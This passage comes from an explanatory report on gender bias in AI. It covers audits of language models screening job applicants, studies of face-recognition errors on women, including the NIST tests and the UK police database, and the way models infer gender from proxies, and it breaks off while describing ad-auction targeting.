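Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) provide the clearest evidence that the direction of the bias has changed over time. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, they gave models from different years the same test. They started with about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, such as analyst, coordinator or assistant, chosen to match the employers in an earlier field experiment. That experiment, which Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed, involved 83,000 applications to 108 large companies.

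For each advertisement, the researchers invented four sets of applicants. Each set had a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman with the same education, work history and age. They then compared each man with the woman of the same race in his set. The 6,006 usable advertisements gave 6,006 × 4 × 2 = 48,048 pairs for each model.

The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager. They gave it the firm's name, the job title, the location, the date and one candidate's profile, and it had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. They set every model to give its most probable answer, so that random variation in its replies would not create a difference between the man and the woman.

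Most pairs don't affect the gap, because the model gives the man and the woman the same answer. The useful pairs are those in which it accepts only one of them. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, accepted only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827. The gap between the two acceptance rates is therefore:

(1,750 − 827) ÷ 48,048 = 0.0192, or 1.92 percentage points in favour of men

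If gender made no difference, the 2,577 split pairs should go each way about equally often, like tosses of a coin. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

(|1,750 − 827| − 1)² ÷ (1,750 + 827) = 922² ÷ 2,577 ≈ 330

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The four sets of candidates for an advertisement are not independent, since a model may treat them all alike. To account for this, Gao and colleagues resampled whole advertisements and got a 95% interval of 1.71 to 2.13 points.

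The statistic is so large partly because there are so many pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the man and the woman the same answer about 95% of the time.

The other 12 models in the gender test date from 2024 to April 2026. Ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap, more than double the next largest, which was 2.12 points for DeepSeek-V3.1. The smallest gap, for Google's Gemma-4-31B, is no longer statistically significant after a strict correction for testing many models. The other two models, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, showed no gap.

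Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed models past neutrality and has since brought them closer to it. OpenAI's models fit this account, but GPT-3.5-turbo, which favours men, is the only model from 2023 in the experiment, so it can't show that old models in general did. Wilson and Caliskan's corrected results also fit the theory poorly, because the three models they tested are all based on Mistral-7B, which also dates from 2023, and mostly favoured women's names.

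It is also doubtful that GPT-3.5-turbo simply copied human employers' treatment of women. Its preference for white names, 2.12 points, was close to the 1.6 points found among employers in the field experiment at 108 companies. But Bertrand and Mullainathan found only small gender differences among applicants for sales jobs, and these went in opposite directions for Black and white names. If the model's preference for men came from human behaviour, that behaviour probably wasn't the kind their callback experiment measured.

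### Penalties that depend on the job

The average over all jobs may be the wrong figure to use. In November 2026, researchers published an experiment in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on how language models write and judge résumés. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, an average of 60 per model in each occupation. They chose each candidate's gender at random and stated it in the instructions. Models then evaluated the applications, and the design separated the effects of the wording from those of the evaluation.

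Even after the researchers removed direct references to gender from the résumés, a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) identified the assigned gender 81% of the time. With equal numbers of women and men, guessing would be right 50% of the time. Language models wrote these résumés, and real people's résumés may reveal more or less about gender.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) reports how often GPT-3.5 used different kinds of adjectives for men and women of several ethnic groups. Under the "regular" persona, a role set in the instructions, 5.6% of the adjectives for Hispanic women concerned warmth, compared with 3.9% for Hispanic men. Words about agency, or taking charge, made up 17.0% for the women and 18.5% for the men. The other groups showed similar small differences under that persona. Changing the instructions can alter a stereotype without removing it. Under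 the "senior" persona, the pattern changed for Black candidates, with women getting more words about agency than men (19.8% against 18.1%) but fewer about competence (11.1% against 14.2%).

In the PNAS study, the average gap between women's and men's screening scores was close to zero. Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, explains in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that the models penalised women in occupations where women are a minority and men in occupations where men are. In the most segregated occupations, scores differed by about 2.7%. Recommended pay differed by 1.6% on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000, which is much less than the real pay gap.

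In occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a woman's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 percentage points lower. A small change in scores can have this effect when many applicants score close to the cut-off. If scores follow a bell curve and half the applicants pass, lowering one group's scores by 12% of a standard deviation reduces its pass rate by 4.8 percentage points.

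A gap of that size is more likely to count as adverse impact when few applicants pass. If 50% of men and 45.2% of women pass, the impact ratio is 0.90. If only 20% of men and 15.2% of women pass, it is 0.76, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

Some press coverage didn't distinguish between jobs. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, told Russian readers that language models might hurt women twice, by writing them weaker résumés and then rating them lower. The warning is fair for women applying for jobs in mostly male fields, but it doesn't describe the average result.

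There were signs of this pattern in earlier tests. Wilson and Caliskan recount that Bloomberg reporters asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rank candidates for several jobs. Black women came first in only 11% of the tests for software engineering, while Hispanic women were twice as likely as men to come first for jobs in human resources. In 2025, Chaturvedi and colleagues ran 332,044 real job postings through mid-sized models. According to Pin, they found that most of the models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs, and reproduced the existing division of men and women between occupations. This is an exception to the results that favour women, and one reason not to assume that Gao and colleagues' findings apply to every recent model.

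### Why the studies disagree

Carrasco Farré thinks the occupational pattern explains why earlier studies contradicted one another, and it could certainly explain some of the disagreement. If a model puts women 5 points behind men in engineering and 5 points ahead in nursing, a researcher who uses 80% engineering jobs and 20% nursing jobs will find a 3-point advantage for men. Another researcher with the opposite mix will find a 3-point advantage for women, and both will have measured the model correctly. Gaebler and colleagues tested only applications for teaching, a field with many women, so the advantage for women they found is what one would expect from the PNAS results.

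The mix of jobs cannot be the whole explanation, though. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo and the later models judged the same candidates for the same jobs, so the difference between their results must come from the models.

The same model's bias can also vary from one test to another. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no gender gap on the American job advertisements but clearly favoured women in the Japanese experiment. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B favoured women on the American advertisements but showed no significant gap in the Japanese experiment. The experiments used different jobs, names and answer formats, so it is hard to tell which of these was responsible.

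The bias a test finds can depend on the form of the answer. A model that gives yes-or-no answers can accept both candidates if it rates them equally, whereas Rozado's models had to choose one. A model that rates two candidates equally and always breaks the tie in favour of the woman would show no bias in a yes-or-no test, but it would pick the woman 100% of the time in a forced choice. Both results would be correct, because the tests measure different things. The yes-or-no test is closer to a tool that rejects everyone below a standard, and the forced choice is closer to picking one name from a strong shortlist.

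The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* reports that a model's choice between candidates can also depend on which one is listed first. An auditor who always listed the man first could therefore mistake a preference for the first candidate for a preference for men. Rozado's swap addresses this problem, because a model that always picked the first CV would choose each gender half the time. But an employer who runs the comparison only once doesn't have this safeguard, and a candidate could lose just because they were listed second.

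Results also differ because researchers signal gender in different ways. In the PNAS experiment, stating a candidate's gender did not always have the same effect as implying it with a name. Names also carry other information, including how common they are. In their main test, Wilson and Caliskan used white names that were more common than the Black names, to reflect the make-up of the US population. When they used white and Black names that appeared about equally often in a large collection of text, the racial result reversed, with Black names doing better in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. If a model's judgements depend on how common a name is, a list of common women's names and rare men's names could produce a gender gap that has little to do with gender.

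A name also affects a model's judgement more when the application contains little else. Wilson and Caliskan found significant gender differences in 63% of tests with full résumés, but in 85.2% of tests with only a name and a job title. Experiments that use short profiles, such as Gao and colleagues', may therefore find larger gaps than the same models would show with long applications.

Finding no gap needs explaining too. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) attributes part of the confusion to researchers who test only one condition and rarely check that their method could detect bias. The complaint is reasonable, but Gao and colleagues' test partly answers it, because it found no gap for GPT-5.4-mini but large gaps for other models. A model may also treat men and women alike because it assesses both badly. According to Pin, Webster audited eight AI screening platforms and found that some models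 with no measurable bias were matching superficial keywords instead of assessing the content of the résumés. Such a tool would pass a paired audit despite being of little use to an employer.

### Can instructions fix the problem?

Most employers can't retrain a language model, but they can tell it to be fair. Carrasco Farré says that in the PNAS experiment, asking the models to be neutral did almost nothing, while asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, many times the original gap. He adds that, in his experience, many companies rely on instructions of this kind.

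One possible reason that asking for neutrality failed is that a model judging a single application doesn't have the score the same résumé would get with a different name. A score of 78 for a female engineer looks reasonable by itself, and the bias appears only when someone finds that the same résumé gets 80 with a man's name.

An instruction to favour women would apply to every job, but the bias favours women for some jobs and men for others. The instruction would therefore add to men's disadvantage in nursing and overcorrect women's disadvantage in engineering. It would also clearly be disparate treatment.

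Employers could instead hide the candidate's gender, and the Manhattan Institute report recommends masking demographic information to reduce unfair treatment. But masking made little difference to the impact ratios in Gaebler and colleagues' audit, and the PNAS classifier's 81% accuracy suggests that AI-written résumés would still contain plenty of clues to gender. Removing names is easy and removes one possible source of bias, but employers still need to compare the results for women and men in each job.

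### From experiments to real hiring

Employers' tools may not behave like the models in these experiments. The models that Gao and colleagues tested answered a short, standard question, and for the GPT-5 models the researchers turned off the hidden reasoning that normally comes before an answer. A vendor might use longer instructions, combine the model's score with other information, or train the model further on its customers' data. Any of these could widen, narrow or reverse the gap.

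People usually take part in the decision too. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Kyra Wilson, who co-wrote the résumé-ranking study, cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review. But her team's experiment suggests that human review may not correct much of the bias. Participants chose among five candidates after seeing recommendations from a simulated AI system, and they tended to adopt its racial biases. Even when the system was severely biased, their decisions were only slightly less biased than its recommendations. The experiment concerned race, and reviewers might be more or less alert to gender bias.

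Small gaps could still matter if many employers use the same model. Carrasco Farré says of the PNAS results that a difference that hardly affects one applicant adds up over thousands or millions of automatic decisions. Estimating the total effect would require knowing which models employers use, for which jobs and with what cut-offs, and the experiments can't provide that information.

They also cover only candidates whose résumés reach the model. Pin examined more than 37,000 recruiter searches on its platform and found that 45.7% set a minimum number of years of experience. A woman who has spent several years caring for children may fall below that minimum and be excluded before a language model reads her résumé.

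## Why do face-analysis systems make more errors on women?

Face-analysis software has made more errors on women than on men in most published tests, often with the highest error rates for Black women. The causes depend on what the software does. Programs that guess a person's gender improved quickly after a 2018 audit exposed their errors. Programs that recognise individuals still tend to confuse two women more often than two men, and training them on equal numbers of women's and men's photos hasn't removed the difference.

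### Guessing gender, checking a match and searching a database

A gender classifier labels the face in a photo "female" or "male", usually the only options. An advertiser might use one to estimate how many women walk past a screen. Verification compares two photos to check whether they show the same person, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. Identification searches a database for faces similar to the one in a single photo, called the probe. Police use it to find the name of someone recorded on camera.

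Verification and identification programs compare faces much as Wilson and Caliskan's models compared résumés, by turning each one into a list of numbers and calculating a similarity score. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain that such a program usually hasn't been trained on images of the people it compares. A gender classifier learns two fixed categories from labelled examples, so results for one kind of program are weak evidence about the other. Grother and colleagues complain that critics of face recognition often cited studies that had tested gender classifiers and not recognition programs.

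The harm also depends on the type of error and how the system is used. If a phone fails to recognise its owner, she can try again. If it accepts a stranger, her data is at risk. A false match in a police search can make someone a suspect.

### *Gender Shades*

The best-known evidence comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a study of gender classifiers. Buolamwini and Gebru wanted to measure errors on darker-skinned women, but existing collections of test photos contained very few of them. In IJB-A, a US government collection designed to be geographically diverse, darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the 500 people.

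They therefore collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had many women in parliament, and their populations tended to have either dark or light skin. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new collection.

Buolamwini and Gebru sorted the portraits by skin type because racial categories vary between countries and each includes many skin tones. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess the risk of skin cancer and which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). Three people labelled the portraits, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker, so a label that was off by one type would usually still put the person in the right group.

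In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the share of each group that each service assigned to the wrong gender.

| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
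| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Two of the services were not very far from guessing when they classified darker-skinned women, since random guessing would give an error rate of 50%. This was hard to see from overall accuracy, which ranged from 87.9% to 93.7% across the three services.

Dark skin alone can't explain the results. Face++ did equally well on darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men, but its error rate was almost six times as high for darker-skinned women as for lighter-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin colour may be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender, such as hairstyles, that were rare in the training data. They couldn't check this, because the companies' documentation didn't describe the training data.

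Photo quality was another possible explanation, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and poses and included both lighter and darker skin. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Photo quality therefore probably doesn't explain most of the gap, although this subset had only about 27 lighter-skinned women.

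Part of the difference in error rates between women and men may come from where the companies set the cut-off between "male" and "female". If the cut-off favours "male", the classifier will misclassify few men and many women. Face++ misclassified 21.3% of women and 0.7% of men, which is the pattern such a cut-off would produce. Moving the cut-off would have reduced the errors on women but increased those on men, and customers could not move it themselves.

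### The re-test and Amazon's objection

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same test on updated versions of the three services and added Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit hadn't named. All three original companies had released updates within seven months of that audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, to about 4% for Face++ and about 17% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for darker-skinned women, compared with 8.66% and 6.60% overall.

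The contrast suggests that public criticism prompted the improvements, though the three companies might have made some of them anyway. Microsoft said it had expanded and revised its training and test photos and improved the classifier. Because it made these changes together, its results can't show how much of the improvement came from better data.

Amazon was selling its face software, Rekognition, to US police at the time. It objected that the re-test covered gender classification, not face recognition, and that Raji and Buolamwini had used an outdated version. It said its own tests of the current version found no significant difference in gender classification accuracy between ethnic groups. Buolamwini replied that she and Raji had tested what Amazon was selling in August 2018, and that a company with such large errors in one face product should expect doubts about its others. Dozens of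 AI researchers signed an open letter defending the study.

Amazon was right that the study couldn't show how well Rekognition identified suspects. But Amazon also sold gender classification, and its objection didn't explain why that product performed so badly on darker-skinned women.

### How a match threshold works

A recognition program needs a rule for turning similarity scores into matches. The usual rule is a threshold: any pair of photos that scores above it counts as a match. Suppose a tester tries three thresholds on 100 pairs of photos that each show the same person twice, 1,000 pairs of different men and 1,000 pairs of different women. The results might look like this:

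| Threshold | True matches found | False matches between men | False matches between women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 of 100 | 0 of 1,000 | 2 of 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 95 of 100 | 2 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 99 of 100 | 20 of 1,000 | 60 of 1,000 |

Lowering the threshold produces more true matches but also more false ones. At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate is 0.2% for men and 1% for women, even though the program applies the same rule to everyone. The operator could lower the women's rate to 0.2% by using a threshold of 0.9 for them. But if women's true matches follow the pattern in the table, the program would then recognise only 80% of women, compared with 95% of men.

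Grother and colleagues report that the vast majority of systems use one fixed threshold for all users. They criticise academic studies that instead compare groups at the same false positive rate, because this hides the differences in false positives that people would experience in practice.

Some investigators use no threshold and ask for the 50 most similar faces, for example. If the person they're searching for isn't in the database, all 50 results are wrong. The false positive rate for such searches is therefore 100% regardless of gender, and the outcome depends on the person who reviews the list.

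### What NIST found

Researchers had noticed lower accuracy for women long before *Gender Shades*. According to *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020), the earliest known report came from a US government test in 2002, and a 2009 review of 25 earlier studies found that men were slightly easier to recognise.

In the far larger 2019 NIST study, Grother and colleagues ran 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people through 189 algorithms from 99 developers. The photos came from police mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. Women had higher false positive rates than men across algorithms and sets of photos, but gender had a smaller effect than race.

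The study also tested searches of an FBI database of 1.6 million mugshots. False positives were more common for African American women, but not with every algorithm, and the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate (Price, 2019, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*).

Industry groups found NIST's data reassuring. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites an example where the false match rate was 0.025% for Black men and 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for white men. It points out that none of these rates exceeds 0.1%.

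Such rates are low for unlocking a phone, but a search makes many comparisons. If each comparison with a different person has a probability f of producing a false match, the probability of at least one false match among N people is:

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

If the database contains 1,000 people of the searched person's own race and gender, the chance of at least one false match is about 10% for white men, 22% for Black men and 63% for Black women. These are rough estimates because they treat the comparisons as independent, and some search programs don't compare faces one at a time. An operator could also reduce false matches by choosing a stricter threshold. Still, an error rate that is tiny for one comparison can make false matches likely in a search of a large database.

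*The Critics Were Wrong*, from the technology think tank ITIF, emphasises that some highly accurate search algorithms had differences in false positives too small for NIST to detect, which is a good reason not to treat the gap as unavoidable. This doesn't help people whose local police have bought a different algorithm, so Grother and colleagues advise every operator to test the one it uses.

NIST still publishes results for verification algorithms in *FRTE Demographics*, which sets each algorithm's threshold so that about 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a false match. It then uses a ratio to compare the typical false match rates for women and men across 25 combinations of age and region of birth, where 1 means parity. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that different algorithms led on different tests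 in the September 2026 update, but demographic disparities persisted.

### The UK police database

British police have used a much more biased algorithm than the best ones in NIST's tests. The Police National Database contains about 19 million custody photos, which police search about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The search software, made by the German company Cognitec, dates from 2020. Cognitec has since updated it several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

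The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test that the Home Office commissioned. The laboratory took photos of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and film extras and some police cadets, and searched for matches among about 180,000 real custody photos, with equal numbers of women and men from each of three ethnic groups. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photo of the volunteer. In a further 3,914 it did not, so any match above the threshold was false. The false positive identification rate is the share of those 3,914 searches that returned at least one false match.

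With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. A threshold of 0.9 produced no false positives and still found 91.9% of the people who were there. Problems appeared at lower settings:

| | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True matches found, everyone | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| False positives, white men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
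| False positives, white women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| False positives, Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| False positives, Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| False positives, Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| False positives, Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

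The rates for all women and all men at that setting, 3.8% and 1.5%, are misleading too. Weighting each group by its number of volunteers suggests that Black women account for nearly four-fifths of the women's rate. Among white and Asian volunteers together, men had a slightly higher rate than women. But at settings of 0.75 and 0.70, women had higher rates than men in all three ethnic groups.

The small sample included 60 Black women, and the laboratory's standard error of 2.6 points implies a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 15% for their false positive rate. The rate for white women amounts to about one false positive in 800 searches. The exact ratio of nearly 100 to 1 between Black and white women is therefore unreliable, but the gap between Black women and Black men is far too large to be due to chance.

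At 0.9, the software found 92.9% of the women who were in the database and 90.8% of the men, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A false positive harms the person in the database who is wrongly matched to the probe image. That person usually has the same ethnicity and gender as the person in the probe, so who is harmed also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results to match the mix of people whom police arrest, about 69% of whom are white men and about 1% Black women. At a threshold of 0.70, white men were 29% of the people wrongly placed at the top of the list, and Black women were 9%. Most victims of false matches would probably be men, because police search for men much more often, but Black women's share would be far out of proportion to the number of searches for them.

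### The argument over the threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold for a possible match, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the change a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. At the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

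The fall is large, but it covers all possible matches, correct or not, so it doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost. The laboratory's figures suggest that a higher threshold removes many more false matches than correct ones. But its volunteers posed for good photographs, and blurred security footage would lower the scores of correct matches too. The council could have found out by checking how many of the lost matches were correct.

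The Home Office and the council wouldn't tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using. But the Home Office said the police setting finds the right person in more than 99% of searches for someone who is in the database. In the laboratory's table, the software reaches 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 and below, where the false positive rates of different groups diverge.

The Home Office published the results in December 2025. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed nobody had told it about the bias earlier. The Home Office argued that trained operators and investigating officers check every match. By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people police have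 questioned because of a false match.

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested it with the same volunteers, and the Home Office says it can run at settings with no significant differences between groups. The department expected to start using it in 2026. On November 4, 2026, the government said in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) that it intended to pass a law on police use of face recognition and create an independent body to enforce standards.

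A week later, the police inspectorate reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. It also found that some investigators didn't know that a match was a lead, not evidence, and that some acted without enough further checks. These findings weaken the Home Office's argument that human review will catch the software's mistakes.

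### How a false match became an arrest

The arrest of Porcha Woodruff, a Black woman in Detroit, shows how human checks can fail. In January 2023, a man reported being robbed and carjacked at gunpoint. A detective obtained video of a woman returning the man's phone to a petrol station, and a face search of the video returned a 2015 mugshot of Woodruff as a possible match. Police put the mugshot in a photo line-up, and the victim picked it out. In February, officers arrested Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, and held her for about 11 hours. According to her lawsuit, nothing in the victim's account or the video indicated that the suspect was pregnant. Prosecutors dropped the case in March.

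The software gave the police the wrong name, and they failed to check it properly. A line-up is a poor check on a face search because the software has already picked someone who looks like the suspect, so an honest witness may well make the same mistake. The detective could have asked where Woodruff had been that day, or whether the woman in the video was pregnant. Detroit's police chief blamed poor investigative work, not the technology. That is a fair account of how the lead became an arrest, but the police would have had no reason to suspect her without the search.

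Woodruff was the first woman publicly known to have been wrongly arrested after a face search in the United States. The earlier known cases involved Black men, which is consistent with police searching for men more often. Better accuracy for women would reduce one source of such arrests, but some critics would still object to the technology. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, considers it too dangerous for police to use whether or not it is accurate (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*).

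### Do unbalanced photo collections cause the gap?

The most common explanation is that developers train these systems on too few photos of women, especially women of colour. Well-known collections of faces have been unbalanced. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an estimate that Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of celebrity photos that researchers long used as a standard test, was 77.5% male and 83.5% white. A model trained on few photos of women has fewer examples from which to learn how one woman's face differs from another's.

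There is good evidence that training data affects error rates by race. Most algorithms in the 2019 NIST study had high false positive rates for East Asian faces, but some algorithms from China had low ones. Every algorithm was tested on the same faces, so the difference must come from how developers built the systems, and Chinese developers probably train on more East Asian faces.

For gender, however, direct experiments suggest that balancing the training data doesn't close the gap. In *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, researchers trained a recognition model from scratch on equal numbers of women and men, with equal numbers of photos of each, and it was still less accurate for women. For *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020), Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer trained 42 models, using two photo collections, three training methods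 and seven ratios of men to women. Balanced data didn't equalize accuracy, and the gap was smallest when the training data contained more photos of men than of women.

These experiments rule out the simplest version of the data explanation, that recognition programs make more errors on women just because they were trained on fewer women. Data could still matter, because a collection with equal numbers of women and men can have few Black women, or show women in a narrower range of ages and poses. The experiments provide little evidence about gender classifiers, whose errors fell sharply after the 2018 audit.

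### Cameras, hair and make-up

Bad photographs mainly cause false negatives. NIST gives the examples of a camera that underexposes dark skin and a fixed-height camera that photographs very short or tall people from an awkward angle. Women are shorter than men on average, so a camera set for men's height could cause more false negatives for women.

The 2019 study shows that photo quality affects which groups have more false negatives. In mugshots, which police take with standardised lighting, African American and white faces had the lowest false negative rates. In lower-quality photos from border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates. Better cameras and lighting could therefore prevent some errors without any change to the software, but they would reduce false positives less, since these also occur with excellent photos.

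Hair and make-up can make two photos of the same woman look less alike. She may wear her hair over her forehead in one and tied back in the other, or wear make-up in only one. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reviews work on these causes, including a 2021 study by Albiero and colleagues. When they compared photos with equal amounts of visible face, women's apparent disadvantage in false negatives (failures to match two photos of the same person) shrank. When they also balanced the photos for make-up, women had fewer false negatives than men.

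When *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* limited its test to photos of women without make-up, the program became better at recognising two photos of the same woman but worse at telling different women apart. Advising women to remove their make-up would therefore reduce false negatives but increase false positives.

### Are women's faces more alike?

NIST attributes most false positives to similarity between faces. Albiero and colleagues found that a recognition program gave higher similarity scores to images of two different women than to images of two different men, and suggested that women's faces may be inherently more alike than men's.

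That conclusion is less certain because the program itself measured the similarity. A program trained mostly on European faces may give high similarity scores to pairs of East Asian people whom a Chinese program easily tells apart. The experiments with balanced training data make it less likely that skewed training data explains the whole gender gap, but they don't rule it out.

Another possible explanation is that beards and moustaches make men's faces differ from one another in ways that women's faces don't. In *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2023), Bhatta and colleagues selected test photos so that hair covered women's and men's faces to a similar extent. The accuracy gap largely disappeared with two recognition programs, for both white and African American faces. This suggests that much of the measured gap comes from hairstyles and facial hair rather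 than the bone structure of women's faces.

When the threshold is high, small differences in similarity scores can produce large differences in false positives. Suppose that the scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve, and that the threshold is three standard deviations above the average. About 0.13% of pairs will exceed it. If one group's scores are half a standard deviation higher, 0.62% of its pairs will exceed the threshold, and if they are a full standard deviation higher, 2.3% will. So if gender and race each raised scores by half a standard deviation, together they could make the false positive rate 17 times as high.

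The same arithmetic explains why the relative gap shrinks at lower thresholds. If the threshold is one standard deviation above the first group's average, the false positive rates are 16% for that group and 50% for the group whose scores are one standard deviation higher, a ratio of about three. In the British test, Black women's false positive rate was roughly 100 times white women's at a threshold of 0.80 but less than five times at 0.70. At the lower threshold, 71.6% of searches for Black women who weren't in the database returned someone else.

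## How can a system that is never told gender treat women differently?

A system without a field for gender can still treat women differently, because other information reveals gender. First names, career breaks, colleges, hobbies and choice of words all differ on average between women and men, and a model will use those differences if they help it predict its training data. In online advertising, women can also miss an ad because it costs more to show it to them than to men. Experiments have found both effects in job advertising. In credit, a regulator investigated the most famous complaint of this kind, about the Apple Card, and found that the evidence did not support it. There is also some evidence that forbidding lenders to use gender can leave women with worse terms.

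### How weak signals add up

A first name usually gives away a person's gender by itself. Without one, a model can combine weaker signals. Suppose a firm has 10,000 female and 10,000 male applicants, and that three features are more common among the women:

| | Share of women | Share of men | Chance that an applicant with this feature is a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career gap of over a year | 30% | 10% | 75% |
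| Psychology degree | 12% | 4% | 75% |
| Yoga listed as a hobby | 20% | 5% | 80% |

None of these features is reliable alone. But if they are unrelated to one another among applicants of the same gender, then 72 women (10,000 × 0.30 × 0.12 × 0.20) and only 2 men have all three, so 97% of the applicants with all three are women. Few applicants have all three, but a résumé contains hundreds of words and dates, and a missing feature is also a clue. Language models could infer gender in this way from the applications that Gaebler and colleagues had stripped of names and pronouns.

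A model's ability to infer gender does harm only if it helps the model predict the ratings it is trained on. Suppose recruiters rated women 10 points lower than equally good men but ignored career gaps, and a developer trains a model on those ratings with gender deleted. Three-quarters of the applicants with a gap are women, so bias lowers that group's average rating by 7.5 points. About 44% of the applicants without a gap are women, so bias lowers their average by 4.4 points. The model will therefore learn to deduct about 3 points for a career gap, although no recruiter did. If it also learns from degrees and hobbies, an applicant with a career gap and a degree and hobby more common among women will score 9.7 points below an unbiased rating, which is nearly the full 10-point penalty.

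When a system penalises a proxy for gender, the few men with all three features lose as much as the women do, and a woman with none of them largely escapes the penalty. Amazon's résumé scorer, for example, could penalise a woman for mentioning a women's chess club, but not if she left it out.

Developers can't simply delete every proxy for gender, because many proxies also help predict how well someone will do the job. A long gap in employment, for example, may mean that someone's technical knowledge is out of date. If developers delete the gap from the data, the model loses that information but can often still infer gender from other features.

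A lawsuit against Meta alleges a similar problem in layoffs. *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers on medical* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the company of choosing whom to lay off partly by activity data and algorithmic rankings, which nobody can build up while on leave. Eight of the 26 are women who took maternity or pregnancy-related leave, and four are men who took parental leave. Meta says that people, not AI, made the decisions. If the allegation is true, a score that counts only activity would put new mothers and fathers who took leave at a disadvantage without any information about gender.

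### How an ad auction can skew an audience

A person who never sees a job advertised can't apply for it. On Facebook, the advertiser chooses who may see an ad, but the platform decides which of those people actually do. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, describe the process, which goes roughly like this:

1. The advertiser supplies the text and image, an audience (such as all US adults), a budget and a goal, such as getting as many clicks as possible.
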